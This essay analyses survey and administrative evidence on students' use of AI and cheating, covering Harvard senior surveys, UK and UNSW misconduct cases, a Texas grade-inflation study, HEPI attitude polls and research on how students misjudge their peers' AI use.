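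The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, surveys each graduating class in May and reports the results under the title *The Graduating Class of [year]*. Before ChatGPT, 22% of seniors in the class of 2021 (Li and Narayanan, 2021) and 28% in the class of 2022 (Bikales and Kurilla, 2022) said they had cheated at Harvard. The share was about 25% for the class of 2023 (Coronell Uribe and Griffin, 2023) and rose to 47% for the class of 2024 (Zhao and Kim, 2024). It then fell to 30% for the class of 2025 (Hill and Peña, 2025) and 25% for the class of 2026 (Lemann and Ory, 2026).

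The newspaper also asked those who admitted cheating what kind of work they had cheated on. Multiplying their answers by the overall rate gives the approximate share of all respondents who cheated in each way:

| Graduating class | Any cheating | Homework | Papers, take-home exams or projects | Live exams | Broke rules with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22% | 18% | 10% | 6% | not asked |
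| 2022 | 28% | 22% | 10% | 5% | not asked |
| 2023 | 25% | 22% | 17% | 10% | no figure |
| 2024 | 47% | 34% | 26% | 8% | over 30% |
| 2025 | 30% | 28% | 18% | 8% | 30% |
| 2026 | 25% | 23% | 16% | 6% or less | 33% |

The last column combines answers to three different questions. The class of 2024 was asked about submitting AI-generated work for assignments that didn't call for it, the class of 2025 about turning in AI-generated work as their own, and the class of 2026 about using AI when their instructor had not permitted it.

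AI is a poor explanation for the peak in 2024. Roughly the same share of students misused AI in all three years, while the share who said they had cheated fell by almost half. The class of 2026 also had ChatGPT from their first semester. If AI had made many more students think of themselves as cheaters, the effect should have been clearest among them, yet they admitted to no more cheating than the class of 2023.

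The 25% figure is also not unusual by older standards. Surveys found about 30% in the class of 2013 (The Harvard Crimson, 2013), 17% a year later (Campus Reform, *17 percent of Harvard’s graduating class admits to cheating in academics*), and 19.5% in 2015 (The Harvard Crimson, *Academics and Extracurriculars*).

In the 2026 results, however, more seniors said they had used AI against an instructor's rules (33%) than said they had cheated at all (25%). At least 8% of respondents must therefore have broken a rule with AI without calling it cheating. If all AI use against the rules counts as cheating, between 33% and 58% of respondents cheated, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Even the lower figure is above the 22% and 28% who admitted cheating in the last two classes before ChatGPT.

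That comparison is somewhat unfair to the class of 2026, because the question about AI named a specific act, while the older question asked students whether they had "cheated." Some students in earlier classes had probably also broken a rule, for example by working together on a problem set, without thinking of it as cheating.

Cheating on papers, take-home exams and projects seems to have become more common, rising from about 10% of respondents in 2021 and 2022 to 16% or more in every class since. AI is well suited to this kind of work, but it may explain only part of the increase, which had already appeared in May 2023, when seniors had had ChatGPT for only about six months of their degree.

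The samples are large enough that a jump from 10% to 16% is unlikely to be chance, but it could still reflect differences in who answered. The Harvard Crimson received 680 replies in 2026, a response rate of 40%. It adjusted its 2022 results for ethnicity and gender, but not its 2023 results. A one-year peak like the one in 2024 could appear if more of the cheaters in that class happened to reply.

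### Misconduct cases

UK universities have recorded a steep rise in AI misconduct. According to figures The Guardian published in 2025, they proved 1.6 cases per 1,000 students in 2022–23 and 5.1 in 2023–24. The newspaper projected 7.5 for 2024–25. Recorded plagiarism fell over the same period.

The University of New South Wales (UNSW), in Sydney, recorded 530 AI cases in 2024, up from 166 in 2023, the first year it counted them separately. Misconduct cases of all kinds rose 43% to 2,274, or about 2.8% of its students (UNSW, 2025). Most of the extra cases were minor plagiarism and poor scholarship. The university thought the increase was probably because staff had detected and recorded more of these cases.

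A count of cases depends on staff as well as students:

recorded cases = acts of misconduct × share noticed × share reported × share proved

A university's rate of proven cheating can rise even if its students' behaviour doesn't change. If 100 of a university's 1,000 students hand in an essay written by a chatbot each year, staff might notice 10 of the essays in the first year, report 4 and prove 2. After some training, they might notice 20 the next year, report 10 and prove 5. The rate would rise from 2 to 5 proven cases per 1,000 students, much like the UK rate between 2022–23 and 2023–24.

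Harvard may be an example of case numbers rising while conduct stayed about the same. The share of students misusing AI barely changed between the classes of 2024 and 2026. Among students who had submitted AI work, however, the share who said they had been caught rose from about 3% to about 7%, including 2.6% whom the university disciplined. The comparison is rough because only about 8 students in the first survey and 16 in the second had been caught.

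Misconduct figures leave out essays that a marker only suspects, and proof is often the hardest step. Dwight Fee, an assistant dean who has served on Harvard's Honor Council, said that the council needs clear evidence of AI misuse: "If we have to get into guessing, it just doesn't become a case" (The Harvard Crimson, quoted in UCLA Faculty Association, 2026). Australian universities apply the same balance-of-probability standard as the UK ombudsman. In *Detecting plagiarism of AI-generated text in student assessments*, Curtis counts a case as detected only when it meets that standard.

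Plagiarism figures also depend on how a university classifies its AI cases. UNSW's schools handled two-thirds of the university's proven AI cases as low-level plagiarism. If another university counts such cases only as AI misconduct, its plagiarism figures could fall simply because the same kind of essay now has a different label. This may explain some of the fall in recorded plagiarism in the UK.

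Case counts also rose before generative AI. Sarat notes that reported misconduct at Ohio State University increased by 57% between 2014 and 2018. Few universities publish figures that outsiders can compare. The Guardian asked 38 Australian public universities for their plagiarism figures and only four responded, according to *UNSW's rising academic misconduct* (Noise at UNSW).

Closer attention from staff can't explain all of the increase in AI cases. In UK surveys, the share of students who put AI-generated text into their assessed work rose from 3% to 12%, and some of them very likely broke a rule. But the records can't show how much of the rise in cases comes from more misconduct by students and how much from closer attention by staff, and they are even weaker evidence about cheating as a whole.

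### Grades before and after ChatGPT

Grades don't depend on what students admit or what staff can prove. If AI does more of the work students hand in, and does it well, grades should rise most in courses that assign the kind of work AI is good at. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, tested this with about 507,000 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, covering every fall semester from 2018 to 2025. Chirikov also worked on the American list experiment from spring 2024.

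Chirikov first used a language model to list the tasks each course's syllabus required, such as writing an essay or reading a paper. A course's exposure to AI is the share of those tasks that involve writing or coding. The university had published the syllabuses in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so instructors could not yet have changed their assignments in response to it.

Grades had been rising for years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would prove little. Chirikov instead used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in more exposed courses with the change in less exposed ones:

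share of A grades = course effect + year effect + β × after × exposure + error

The course effect accounts for courses that always award many As, and the year effect accounts for anything that raises or lowers grades in every course that year. "After" is 1 from 2023 onward and 0 before. β is therefore the extra rise in a course that consists entirely of writing and coding, compared with a course that has neither.

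Chirikov estimated β, the extra rise in the share of As for a course consisting only of writing and coding tasks, at 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 19. This is about 30% of the 2022 average share of As, which was 44%. Axios reported this in *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026) as a 30% rise in excellent grades in "classes where AI is useful". But few courses consist only of writing and coding. These made up 24% of the tasks in the average course, which implies an extra rise of about 3 points (0.24 × 13).

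Chirikov also told Axios, "We have a C student who is now an A student," but the grades in the study don't show this. The share of As grew mainly through declines in A-minuses and B-pluses, and the share of Cs did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The study also could not follow individual students, because Chirikov had only the totals for each course.

Grades could also have risen without cheating, if students learned more with AI's help or if stronger students moved into writing and coding courses. In either case, Chirikov argues, students should also do better in supervised exams. If AI is doing the work for them, the gains should appear mainly in courses where homework counts for a lot. Chirikov divided the courses at the median share of take-home work, 30% of the final grade. The table gives the estimated extra rise in A grades in percentage points.

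| Weight of homework in the final grade | Course with only writing and coding tasks | Course with an average share of them |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the median | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Above the median | 17.8 | 4.3 |

The 1.7-point rise is too small to distinguish from zero. The 16-point gap between the two groups is statistically significant but imprecise, with an interval from about 4 to 29 points.

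Other checks support the result. Before ChatGPT, grades in more and less exposed courses had moved in parallel. Grades did not rise unusually in courses with many oral presentations, which AI can't give on a student's behalf. The results also held when Chirikov excluded the pandemic semester of fall 2020 and when Chirikov accounted for changes of instructor. Chirikov cites a 2025 study by Hausman and colleagues that found a similar pattern at an Israeli university, where grades rose in courses with take-home assessment.

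The homework test makes it unlikely that better learning or stronger students explain most of the rise. It can't fully rule them out, because Chirikov had only final course grades and could not compare the same students' homework and exam results. AI may also have taught students skills that homework rewards and exams don't, such as revising a long essay. And instructors in homework-heavy courses may have started grading more generously for their own reasons.

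The study can't separate forbidden AI use from permitted use, which is a bigger problem for measuring cheating. The Texas university had no general rule on how students could use AI, and by 2025 about 63% of the courses had their own policy. A student whose instructor allowed AI could have used it to earn a higher grade without cheating. The study is therefore good evidence that AI now does some of the work behind students' grades, but weaker evidence that more students break the rules.

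The rise in grades counts against the idea that AI merely replaced older ways of cheating. If students who used to copy good homework from a friend now copied equally good homework from a chatbot, grades would have stayed about the same. For grades to rise, either more students must be getting help or the help must have improved.

### Whether AI creates new cheaters

Curtis and Sarat both think that AI has mainly given a new tool to students who would have cheated anyway. Sarat argues that many students learn to cheat before they reach university. He cites a survey of 70,000 American high school students in which 64% admitted cheating on a test and 58% admitted plagiarism. When he asked a group who had just finished their first year of college how many had cheated in high school, most of them raised their hands. This shows that cheating is not new, but it could still have become more common.

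Curtis has more direct evidence that AI copying was concentrated among students who also plagiarized in other ways. If 14% of students copied from AI and only 2% of students plagiarized in that way alone, about six in seven of those who copied from AI had also plagiarized in another way. Roughly 21% of students who had plagiarized in another way had copied from AI, compared with about 5% of the rest.

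The argument that cheating has increased starts from how easy AI makes it. Students who wanted someone else to write an essay once had to pay for it or find a willing friend, and then trust the writer to keep quiet. These obstacles may have stopped many students who had no strong moral objection, and a chatbot removes them. A student may also begin by asking a chatbot for an outline and end up handing in whole paragraphs it wrote, without ever deciding to cheat.

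Curtis's results are more compatible with this view than they seem. The most common forms of plagiarism in the 2024 survey were minor. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, 38.8% of students had copied a source's words and cited it, but presented the passage as a paraphrase. Another 38.3% had paraphrased a source without citing it. Only 1.3% had taken someone else's work without that person's knowledge. A student who once forgot some quotation marks and now hands in essays written by a chatbot therefore counts as someone who already plagiarized, although most people would say the student started cheating because of AI.

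The order of these behaviors is also uncertain. Students reported all their past behavior in a single survey, so some may have copied from AI before they plagiarized in other ways.

It helps to distinguish replacing old methods from adding to them. Imagine 100 students, 60 of whom used to copy something twice a year. A chatbot then appears, and 14 students copy from it twice a year. There are three simple possibilities:

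| | Students who cheat | Acts of cheating per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 60 | 120 |
| The 14 already cheated and gave up their old methods | 60 | 120 |
| The 14 already cheated and kept their old methods | 60 | 148 |
| The 14 had never cheated before | 74 | 148 |

A survey limited to cheating with AI would show a rate of 14% in all three cases. A survey of whether students have ever cheated in any way would detect the new cheaters but would not show whether the others now cheat more often.

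Curtis's own summary is that students who plagiarized in some other way may now plagiarize from AI "as well", adding it to their old methods. Turnitin's *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range* (2026) also describes AI as an addition, reporting that the share of traditional plagiarism has stayed consistent. AI text has become very common. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* gives Turnitin's figures for October 2025 to April 2026 and warns that a high AI score does not show that a student broke a rule. Turnitin sells the software that produces these figures and has an interest in both kinds of copying looking common.

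The fall in recorded plagiarism at UK universities suggests that students have given up older methods of cheating. But if Turnitin is right that copying from ordinary sources has held steady, some of the fall must be because staff are pursuing fewer plagiarism cases or recording them as AI misconduct.

Most students who cheat with AI had probably broken some rule before, often a minor one, and AI has probably made their cheating more frequent or more serious. It has also led some otherwise honest students to cheat. The 2% at Western Sydney who had copied only from AI are a reasonable low estimate of this group for 2024, before AI use became as common as it is now. The Harvard figures suggest that the group could be larger, especially if it includes students who don't regard their AI use as cheating.

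Better data could settle much of this. The Western Sydney questionnaire asks how often students have cheated in each way, so researchers could check whether those who copy from AI use the older methods less than similar students did in 2019. Curtis deposited a dataset for the study in February 2026. To find out who is new to cheating, researchers would need to follow the same students from their first weeks at university and ask each year about specific acts, including how much of each assignment AI wrote. Repeating the 2022 New Zealand survey at the same institutions would be quicker, and would allow a direct comparison that covers exams and forbidden teamwork as well as plagiarism.

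## What students count as honest use of AI

Students accept AI that explains a concept or suggests an idea much more readily than AI that writes the work they hand in. The fullest record of these views comes from three surveys of UK undergraduates by the think tank HEPI. Kortext, which sponsored the surveys, makes AI study tools and so has an interest in AI use looking normal.

*Provide or punish?* (Freeman, 2024) found that 53% of 1,250 students polled in November 2023 had used generative AI for assessed work, and 3% had put AI-generated text directly into that work. Both shares rose in the next two editions of the survey. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025), which polled 1,041 students in December 2024, found shares of 88% and 8%. In *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), which polled 1,054 students in December 2025, the shares were 94% and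 12%.

### What UK students find acceptable

Students in each survey could also tick any number of AI uses they would "typically consider" acceptable for assessed work. The last column shows how many had used AI in each way.

| Use of AI for assessed work | Acceptable, Nov 2023 | Acceptable, Dec 2024 | Acceptable, Dec 2025 | Had done it, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 66% | 63% | 58% | 61% |
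| Summarizing an article | 53% | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Suggesting research ideas | 54% | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Structuring the student's thoughts | not asked | 50% | 43% | 39% |
| Searching the internet | not asked | not asked | 39% | 36% |
| Generating text that the student then edits | 17% | 25% | 23% | 25% |
| Generating text, then editing it with a digital tool | 7% | 21% | 22% | 17% |
| Making visuals, audio or other media | not asked | not asked | 18% | 13% |
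| Including AI-generated text directly | 3% | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| None of these | 15% | 5% | 4% | 6% |

Students now use AI more as a study aid but are less likely to consider it acceptable. The share who had used AI to explain a concept rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2025, while the share who found this acceptable fell from 66% to 58%. Acceptance of summaries and of help with structure each fell by 7 points in the last year, more than chance would easily explain. Some of the decline may be due to a change in the questionnaire. HEPI added two options in 2025, so a student who would once have ticked "explaining concepts" might have ticked "searching the internet" instead. Stephenson and Armstrong advise caution in comparing the editions.

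Acceptance of unedited AI text, by contrast, rose from 6% to 15% in a single year. The same company, Savanta, ran both polls, and the rise is far too large to be due to chance. It is the clearest sign in these surveys that students judge a particular use of AI less harshly than before, although 85% still did not select it as acceptable.

Some of those who did may have been describing new rules rather than a new idea of honesty. "Directly" could cover a quoted and credited passage, or an assignment that requires students to use a chatbot. More students also say their university encourages them to use AI (36% in 2025, up from 28% a year earlier). Students weren't asked to imagine that their course banned AI, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the survey.

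The changes between 2023 and 2024 are harder to interpret because HEPI polled the first group through UCAS, the UK's university admissions service, and the second through Savanta. Age also matters, since 28% of students aged 25 or over in the first survey accepted none of the listed uses, compared with 12% of those aged 20 to 24. A younger sample would therefore look more tolerant. Oddly, the older group was also more likely to admit submitting unedited AI text (5.5% compared with 1.8%).

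Freeman's summary of the December 2024 poll gives a much higher figure for AI text, with 18% of students having included it "directly in their work". The body of the report shows that these students had generated text with AI and then edited it with a digital tool. It reports that 8% had included AI text directly and 25% had edited it themselves. Students could choose several answers, so the three groups can overlap, and between 25% and 51% of students had put AI text into assessed work in some form.

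The difference between the 8% and the 18% may also be smaller than it looks. The first survey's label for the same category was editing "with AI". A student who generates a paragraph with a chatbot and polishes it with another program may not have written any of it.

Students elsewhere also accept some AI help. In *The rapid rise of generative AI and its implications for academic integrity*, Gruenhagen, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) asked students in Australia about using chatbots for help with assessments. More than a third had done this, and many did not automatically see it as a breach of academic integrity, according to *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI*, a review of 16 texts by Dagtekin and Erkalkan (2026). The students may well have been right, since "help" includes explanations and other uses that many courses allow.

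### The same code judged in Toronto and Seoul

Researchers can avoid this vagueness by having everyone judge the same act. For *Did Alice Do Wrong?* (2025), Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues gave eight scenarios to 262 students at the University of Toronto Scarborough and 48 at Sungkyunkwan University in Seoul in fall 2024. In each, a student named Alice uses AI for an assignment in an introductory programming course. In one, she can't fix a bug, so she asks the AI for a working version of her function and copies it into her program. In another, she makes the same request but reads the answer, understands her mistake and corrects her own code.

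Students rated two statements about each scenario from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Toronto, average | Sungkyunkwan, average |
|---|---|---|
| Alice acted unethically | 2.60 | 1.78 |
| What Alice did would be against the rules in my institution | 2.81 | 1.80 |

All four averages are below the neutral point of 3, partly because Alice ends up writing or correcting the code herself in five of the eight scenarios. The Toronto students were stricter on both questions, and the gap was widest in the three scenarios where Alice copied code into her assignment. When she only read a generated solution, closed the window and wrote her own, the two groups did not clearly differ on whether she had acted unethically.

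Harrington and colleagues describe the policies at the two universities as identical, so they attribute the gap to culture. They argue that Canadian students value individual achievement more, while Korean students are more likely to treat knowledge as shared. The two groups held similar views on whether AI was harming academic integrity and learning, so the Toronto students weren't simply more hostile to AI.

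But the study compares only one university in each country. The Toronto students were taking an introductory programming course much like Alice's, while most of the Korean students were in their third or fourth year and taking courses related to data science. The Korean students may therefore have seen a short function as a routine detail rather than the thing Alice was supposed to learn. Harrington and colleagues found no effect of year of study, but they had only 48 Korean students, few of them beginners, so this is a weak check. They also warn that students in the two countries may use rating scales differently.

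The question about "the rules in my institution" had no single correct answer, because both universities let instructors decide whether students could use AI. Students may have answered based on their own instructor's rule, or guessed.

### Not knowing a rule and not accepting it

Students may break a rule on AI because they do not know that it exists or how it applies, because they know it but see nothing wrong with breaking it, or because pressure leads them to break a rule they agree with. Clearer rules could help students who are confused but would do little for the others.

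*Knowing the Rules Is Not Enough* (Bischof, Schön and colleagues, 2026) found that confusion about AI rules was common among 151 students surveyed in two computing-related programs in Hannover, Germany, in November and December 2024. Only 26% said they knew their university's rules, while 62% said they did not and the rest gave no answer. Of the 127 who used AI in their studies, 72% did not know whether their use complied with the rules, 17% thought it did, and 5.5% thought it did not.

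*A Systematic AI Adoption Framework for Higher Education* (Neumann, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) reports different results from the same survey, with 43.7% of students unsure whether they complied, 37.2% thinking they did and 19.1% thinking they might not. The 72% is the safer figure because Bischof and colleagues give the number of students behind each answer, and these add up to 127. Either way, a large share of students couldn't say whether they were following the rules.

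Bischof and colleagues describe the association between knowing the rules and using AI as weak to moderate, though they give no coefficient. Even students who said they knew the rules were often unsure whether they complied. They seem to have had more trouble applying the rules than accepting them. The department's guidelines dealt mainly with theses and other written assignments, so a student could have read them and still not known whether they were allowed to use AI to help debug a program. Nearly a third of the respondents were in their first semester, which may explain some of the uncertainty, but Neumann and colleagues found that many students still did not know the rules near the end of their degree.

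UK students sound much more confident. In HEPI's surveys, the share who said their institution had a clear policy on AI rose from 63% in 2023 to 80% in 2024. But students who believe a clear policy exists may not know how to apply it. One respondent in 2024 wrote that their university called AI use misconduct while posters around campus encouraged it, and added, "I can't tell whether I'm ok to use it or not".

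Many students say they would obey an explicit ban on AI. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed 634 students at Middlebury College in Vermont between December 2024 and February 2025 about how different policies would affect their likelihood of using AI. An explicit ban reduced intended use by 39 percentage points. If most students rejected such bans, the drop should have been much smaller. However, students may overstate their obedience in a survey, and Contractor and Reyes did not observe students' behavior under a real ban. The reduction was larger among women than among men, so a ban might also affect some groups more than others.

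Ignorance of the rules on AI was less common at Middlebury than in Hannover. At Middlebury, 19% of students said they did not understand the rules, but only 33% knew how to cite AI, so a student who wants to be open about using a chatbot may not know how. Classroom policies may matter more than university ones. Dagtekin and Erkalkan cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which classroom policies had more influence on students.

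Ignorance of the rules can't explain why some Harvard seniors used AI without permission but did not call it cheating, because they knew the instructor had not allowed it. They may have thought the rule was too minor for breaking it to count as cheating, or that the rule itself was wrong.

The ratings of Alice show the same distinction less clearly. Students were slightly more likely to say that she had broken a rule than that she had acted unethically. But the two ratings had a correlation above 0.8, so students who thought she had broken a rule usually also thought she had acted unethically. Since the scenarios did not mention any rules, students may have inferred them from their own sense of right and wrong.

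In December 2024, slightly more UK students had included AI text directly in their work (8%) than found this acceptable (6%), which Freeman took as a sign that a small group was acting against its own judgment. A year later, more students accepted the practice (15%) than had done it (12%). The group may still have existed, because some students who accept the practice may never have tried it.

Students who avoid AI often do so for reasons other than honesty. When HEPI asked in 2025 what made students less likely to use it, 42% chose the risk that their institution would accuse them of cheating, and only 19% chose unfairness to students who don't use AI. A year earlier, the figures were 53% and 21%. Some of the fear is about false accusations, so it doesn't show that these students would cheat if they could get away with it. But if fear keeps many students from using AI, they may use it more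 as the fear fades, even if their views on what is fair stay the same.

### Which parts of a text must be the student's own

More UK students accept AI help with an essay's ideas than with its wording. In December 2025, 46% accepted AI suggestions for research ideas and 43% accepted help with structuring their thoughts, but only 23% accepted AI text that the student had edited. Their views fit the common rule that allows AI for brainstorming but not for writing. Çelik considers this rule unfair to students writing in a second language.

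Other students would let AI help with the wording as long as the argument is their own. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of how students use AI in academic writing, describes one group that used AI to polish their language but kept control of the argument and structure. One of them said that if academic writing is reliable, "it doesn't really matter who wrote the specific wording in the end".

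Another group of students in the same study used AI to explore a topic and outline a paper, but interpreted the material themselves and wrote in their own voice. One said AI was good for "giving a skeleton" but that they kept their own tone and organization. Another wanted to write certain passages themselves because "my personality and identity get into the text" there. A rule that limits AI to planning would suit these students, but not the student who thinks the exact wording is unimportant.

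Some students may feel that a text is theirs even if AI wrote most of it. *It's OK Because* (2026), a study of how students justify using AI in their writing, cites research in which people felt more ownership of AI text when it reflected their own ideas, experiences and choices. Accepting, rejecting and editing suggestions strengthened this feeling. The study also describes "vibe-writing", in which a student guides ChatGPT with prompts while it writes most or all of the essay. A student who spends an evening doing this may sincerely call the essay their own work, but an instructor can learn very little from it about whether the student can write a paragraph.

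There is less evidence on whether students consider it honest to use AI to check and correct their work. HEPI's list of acceptable uses has no option for AI proofreading of a student's own text, although 37% of students in 2025 had used tools such as Grammarly to improve or edit their writing. The closest comparison is between the two scenarios in which Alice's code has a bug. AI finds the bug in both, but in one she also submits the AI's code.

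Students' ratings depended far more on how much AI code Alice submitted than on how well she understood it or when she used the tool. This suggests that students judge AI use somewhat as they judge plagiarism, by where the material came from. If coursework is meant to show learning, understanding should matter a great deal.

However, the scenarios don't fully separate the two factors. Harrington and colleagues classed Alice as showing high understanding when she copied in a corrected version of a function she couldn't fix herself. Students may have doubted that she understood it and marked her down for that as well as for copying.

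Students disagree even about whether to support AI at all. Gao, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *To Use or Not to Use*, analyzed answers from 156 undergraduate and graduate students and found that 37% did not support its use by either students or faculty, while 31% supported both. The rest supported it for only one of the two groups. In HEPI's latest survey, only 4% of students found none of the listed uses acceptable. The samples and questions differ, and someone who doesn't support "AI use" in general may still see no harm in asking a chatbot to explain a theorem. But Newton's respondents in the UK also disagreed about specific acts.

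These disagreements come from different ideas about which parts of academic work matter. One student in HEPI's 2025 poll valued AI for summarizing dense readings and generating drafts or outlines, which left more time for "critical analysis and deeper understanding". Another wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all." In a comment below HEPI's online summary of the survey by Stephenson and Armstrong, Paul Vincent Smith said a colleague thought the first statement "just sounds like a fancy version of the second". The first student seems to regard reading and drafting as chores that come before the real thinking, while Smith's colleague seems to regard them as part of it.

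## What students believe about each other's AI use

Students have to guess what their classmates do with AI and think of it, and a whole group can guess wrong in the same direction, which is called pluralistic ignorance. Miller describes an early example from a survey of American college students published in 1931. Most White fraternity members said privately that they did not object to admitting racial minorities, but they consistently voted to keep them out because they believed most other members objected.

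A norm of honest work can weaken in a similar way. In the imagined class of 30, some students stopped doing their own work because of a false belief about their classmates, although nobody had changed their mind about what was right.

People judge a large group by the members they notice. Miller cites a 1972 study at Vassar College in which students overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students and faculty were also the loudest. Students may misjudge their peers' AI use for the same reason, since they are more likely to notice a classmate with ChatGPT open in a lecture than one who wrote an essay alone at home.

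### The University of Chicago survey

For *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. The survey took place in the winter of 2024–25, according to Alex Imas in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025). About 60% of the students said they used AI, but according to The Hechinger Report, 90% said the average student on campus did. Students' median estimate of how often a typical peer used AI was four to five days a week, while their most common answer for themselves was zero to one.

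Alex Kale, a computer scientist and co-author of the study, reasons that the two percentages should match because the respondents are one another's peers (University of Chicago). On this reasoning, some students must be hiding their own use, overestimating other people's, or both. If T is the true percentage of students who use AI, then

90 − 60 = (T − 60) + (90 − T)

The first bracket is concealment and the second is misjudgment. They add up to 30 whatever T is, so we can't tell from the survey how much each contributes.

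| True share who use AI | Points due to concealment | Points due to misjudgment | Share of users who denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 30 | None |
| 75% | 15 | 15 | 1 in 5 |
| 90% | 30 | 0 | 1 in 3 |

To find out which explanation was right, the researchers showed the result to 98 undergraduates in a separate online survey and asked why the gap existed. Most answers concerned shame. Students said admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone, and one mentioned fear of expulsion. Another took the opposite view, that a small group relied on AI for coursework and led others to assume most students did. Ling and colleagues concluded that social desirability bias was a key cause of the gap, and Imas puts the true figure at about 90%.

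The second survey only weakly supports this conclusion. The 98 students were guessing why other students had answered as they did, so relying on their answers assumes that students judge each other accurately, which is the point in question. Imas also mentions seeing ChatGPT open on laptops throughout the classroom, but such visible use could lead students to overestimate how much their peers use AI.

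Other surveys are better evidence that 60% was too low. At Middlebury College, 83% of students reported using AI in the same academic year. If the true share in Chicago was also 83%, concealment would account for 23 of the 30 points. But the Middlebury students admitted their use in a survey too, and it's unclear why students in Chicago would have been so much more reluctant to admit it.

A third possible explanation is the wording of the question, which could produce a gap even if no student lied or was mistaken. If 60 of 100 students use AI and all 100 know this, all of them can truthfully tell a survey that the average student uses AI, because most students do. The gap would then be 40 points. The question about days of use doesn't have this problem, so there probably was a real gap at Chicago, but the 30-point figure is a poor measure of it.

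Imas says that only records of what students do on their computers could settle the matter. A list experiment would be an easier way to estimate the true rate of AI use, and the difference between that rate and the students' estimate for their peers would be misjudgment. But it would need far more students. With 338 respondents and a design as precise as Newton's, the standard error would be about 12 points, too large to show how much of a 30-point gap is misjudgment. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of such methods, also warns that they can confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

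Students also report higher numbers for their peers than for themselves when asked about habits that nobody has much reason to hide. In a 2025 survey on Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance* page, students thought the typical student received 2.2 non-essential packages every two weeks, but reported receiving only 1.0 themselves. Students surveyed in 2024 put their peers' caffeine intake higher than their own by roughly a cup of coffee a day. A gap between what students report about themselves and about others therefore doesn't prove that they are concealing something.

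### How the gap varies with the use of AI

A larger survey from 2026 suggests that students misjudge one another most about the uses they regard as dishonest. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, questioned students at Dartmouth College and a national sample, which Dartmouth (2026) puts at 1,003 students. Contractor and Reyes give these results for the Dartmouth students:

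| Use of AI | Say they do it frequently | Average estimate for peers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 66.4% | 72.3% | 6 points |
| Drafting essays | 17.0% | 63.4% | 46 points |

Concealment would produce this pattern, because students have more reason to hide using AI to draft essays than using it to explain a theorem. But concealment is unlikely to account for the full 46-point gap. If students' estimate of their peers' use were correct, almost three in four of the students who frequently drafted essays with AI would have had to deny it.

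In the list experiments in Vietnam and the UK, the share of students who admitted cheating when asked directly was about 40% of the list estimate. If Dartmouth students were equally reluctant to admit drafting essays with AI, the true share who did so would be about 42%, and their estimate for their peers would still be 21 points too high. This calculation is rough because both list estimates were imprecise. Drafting an essay with AI is probably easier to admit than "cheating", so fewer students would have denied it and the overestimate would be larger.

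Students can overestimate how many of their peers use AI even when their observations are accurate. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, reports that most surveyed students said they knew peers who used AI for tasks such as writing essays. If 17% of students do this, a student with ten randomly chosen friends has an 84% chance of having at least one friend who does. Most students can therefore truthfully say they know someone who uses AI this way even if most students don't.

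Students may be better at judging how many of their peers use AI at all, though this depends on what counts as regular use. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes asked what percentage of students regularly used AI for schoolwork. The average guess was 64.5%, close to the 62% of the same 474 respondents who reported using it at least a few times a month. Only about 37% of the full sample used it at least a few times a week, and by that standard the guess was about 28 points too high.

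Results from computing courses are also mixed. In *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024), 148 students in a programming course that allowed AI thought their classmates used it more than those classmates reported. The students had no formal reason to hide their use, which makes misjudgment a more likely explanation for the gap. *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) concludes from 2024 data that students underestimate their peers' use. About 75% of its respondents used AI for homework at least occasionally, and half of them guessed that 75% or more of their peers did. But the other half guessed lower, so the guesses, though they varied widely, were centered on the reported rate rather than consistently below it.

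### Shame and hiding

Computing students describe taking steps to hide their use of AI. For *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 undergraduates at four US research universities between July and November 2025. One student dimmed the screen. Another switched tabs when the professor walked past, despite only using ChatGPT to summarize or explain a text. Eight of the 19 were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly, but many of them told nobody else.

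One student closed the ChatGPT tab as soon as she had her answer, but said she judged classmates she saw using it. If many students behave this way, each will see a lot of disapproval of AI and little of its use, and could overestimate how much their classmates disapprove of it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that this kind of misperception, called pluralistic ignorance, may be occurring, but they did not measure what students believed about one another.

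The Chicago and Dartmouth students gave high estimates of how many of their peers use AI, even though hiding AI use should also make it seem less common. They may have seen enough open use to assume much more in private. A student could therefore overestimate both how many classmates have AI write their essays and how much classmates would look down on someone for asking it for an explanation. The first mistake weakens the norm of honest work, and the second discourages students from declaring permitted use.

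Psychologists often distinguish guilt about something a person did, which tends to make them put it right, from shame about the kind of person they are, which tends to make them hide. The students in these interviews felt both, but mostly carried on using AI. One described a cycle of using it, feeling ashamed, resolving to stop, and then using it again because an assignment was due. Shame seems to have led students to hide their AI use more than to reduce it.

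These feelings are partly evidence that the old norm survives. One student said, "I wish I was doing this myself." Another, who had used AI to help with her own work, felt guilty when a classmate talked about doing badly. Both reactions make sense for someone who believes students should do their own work and compete fairly.

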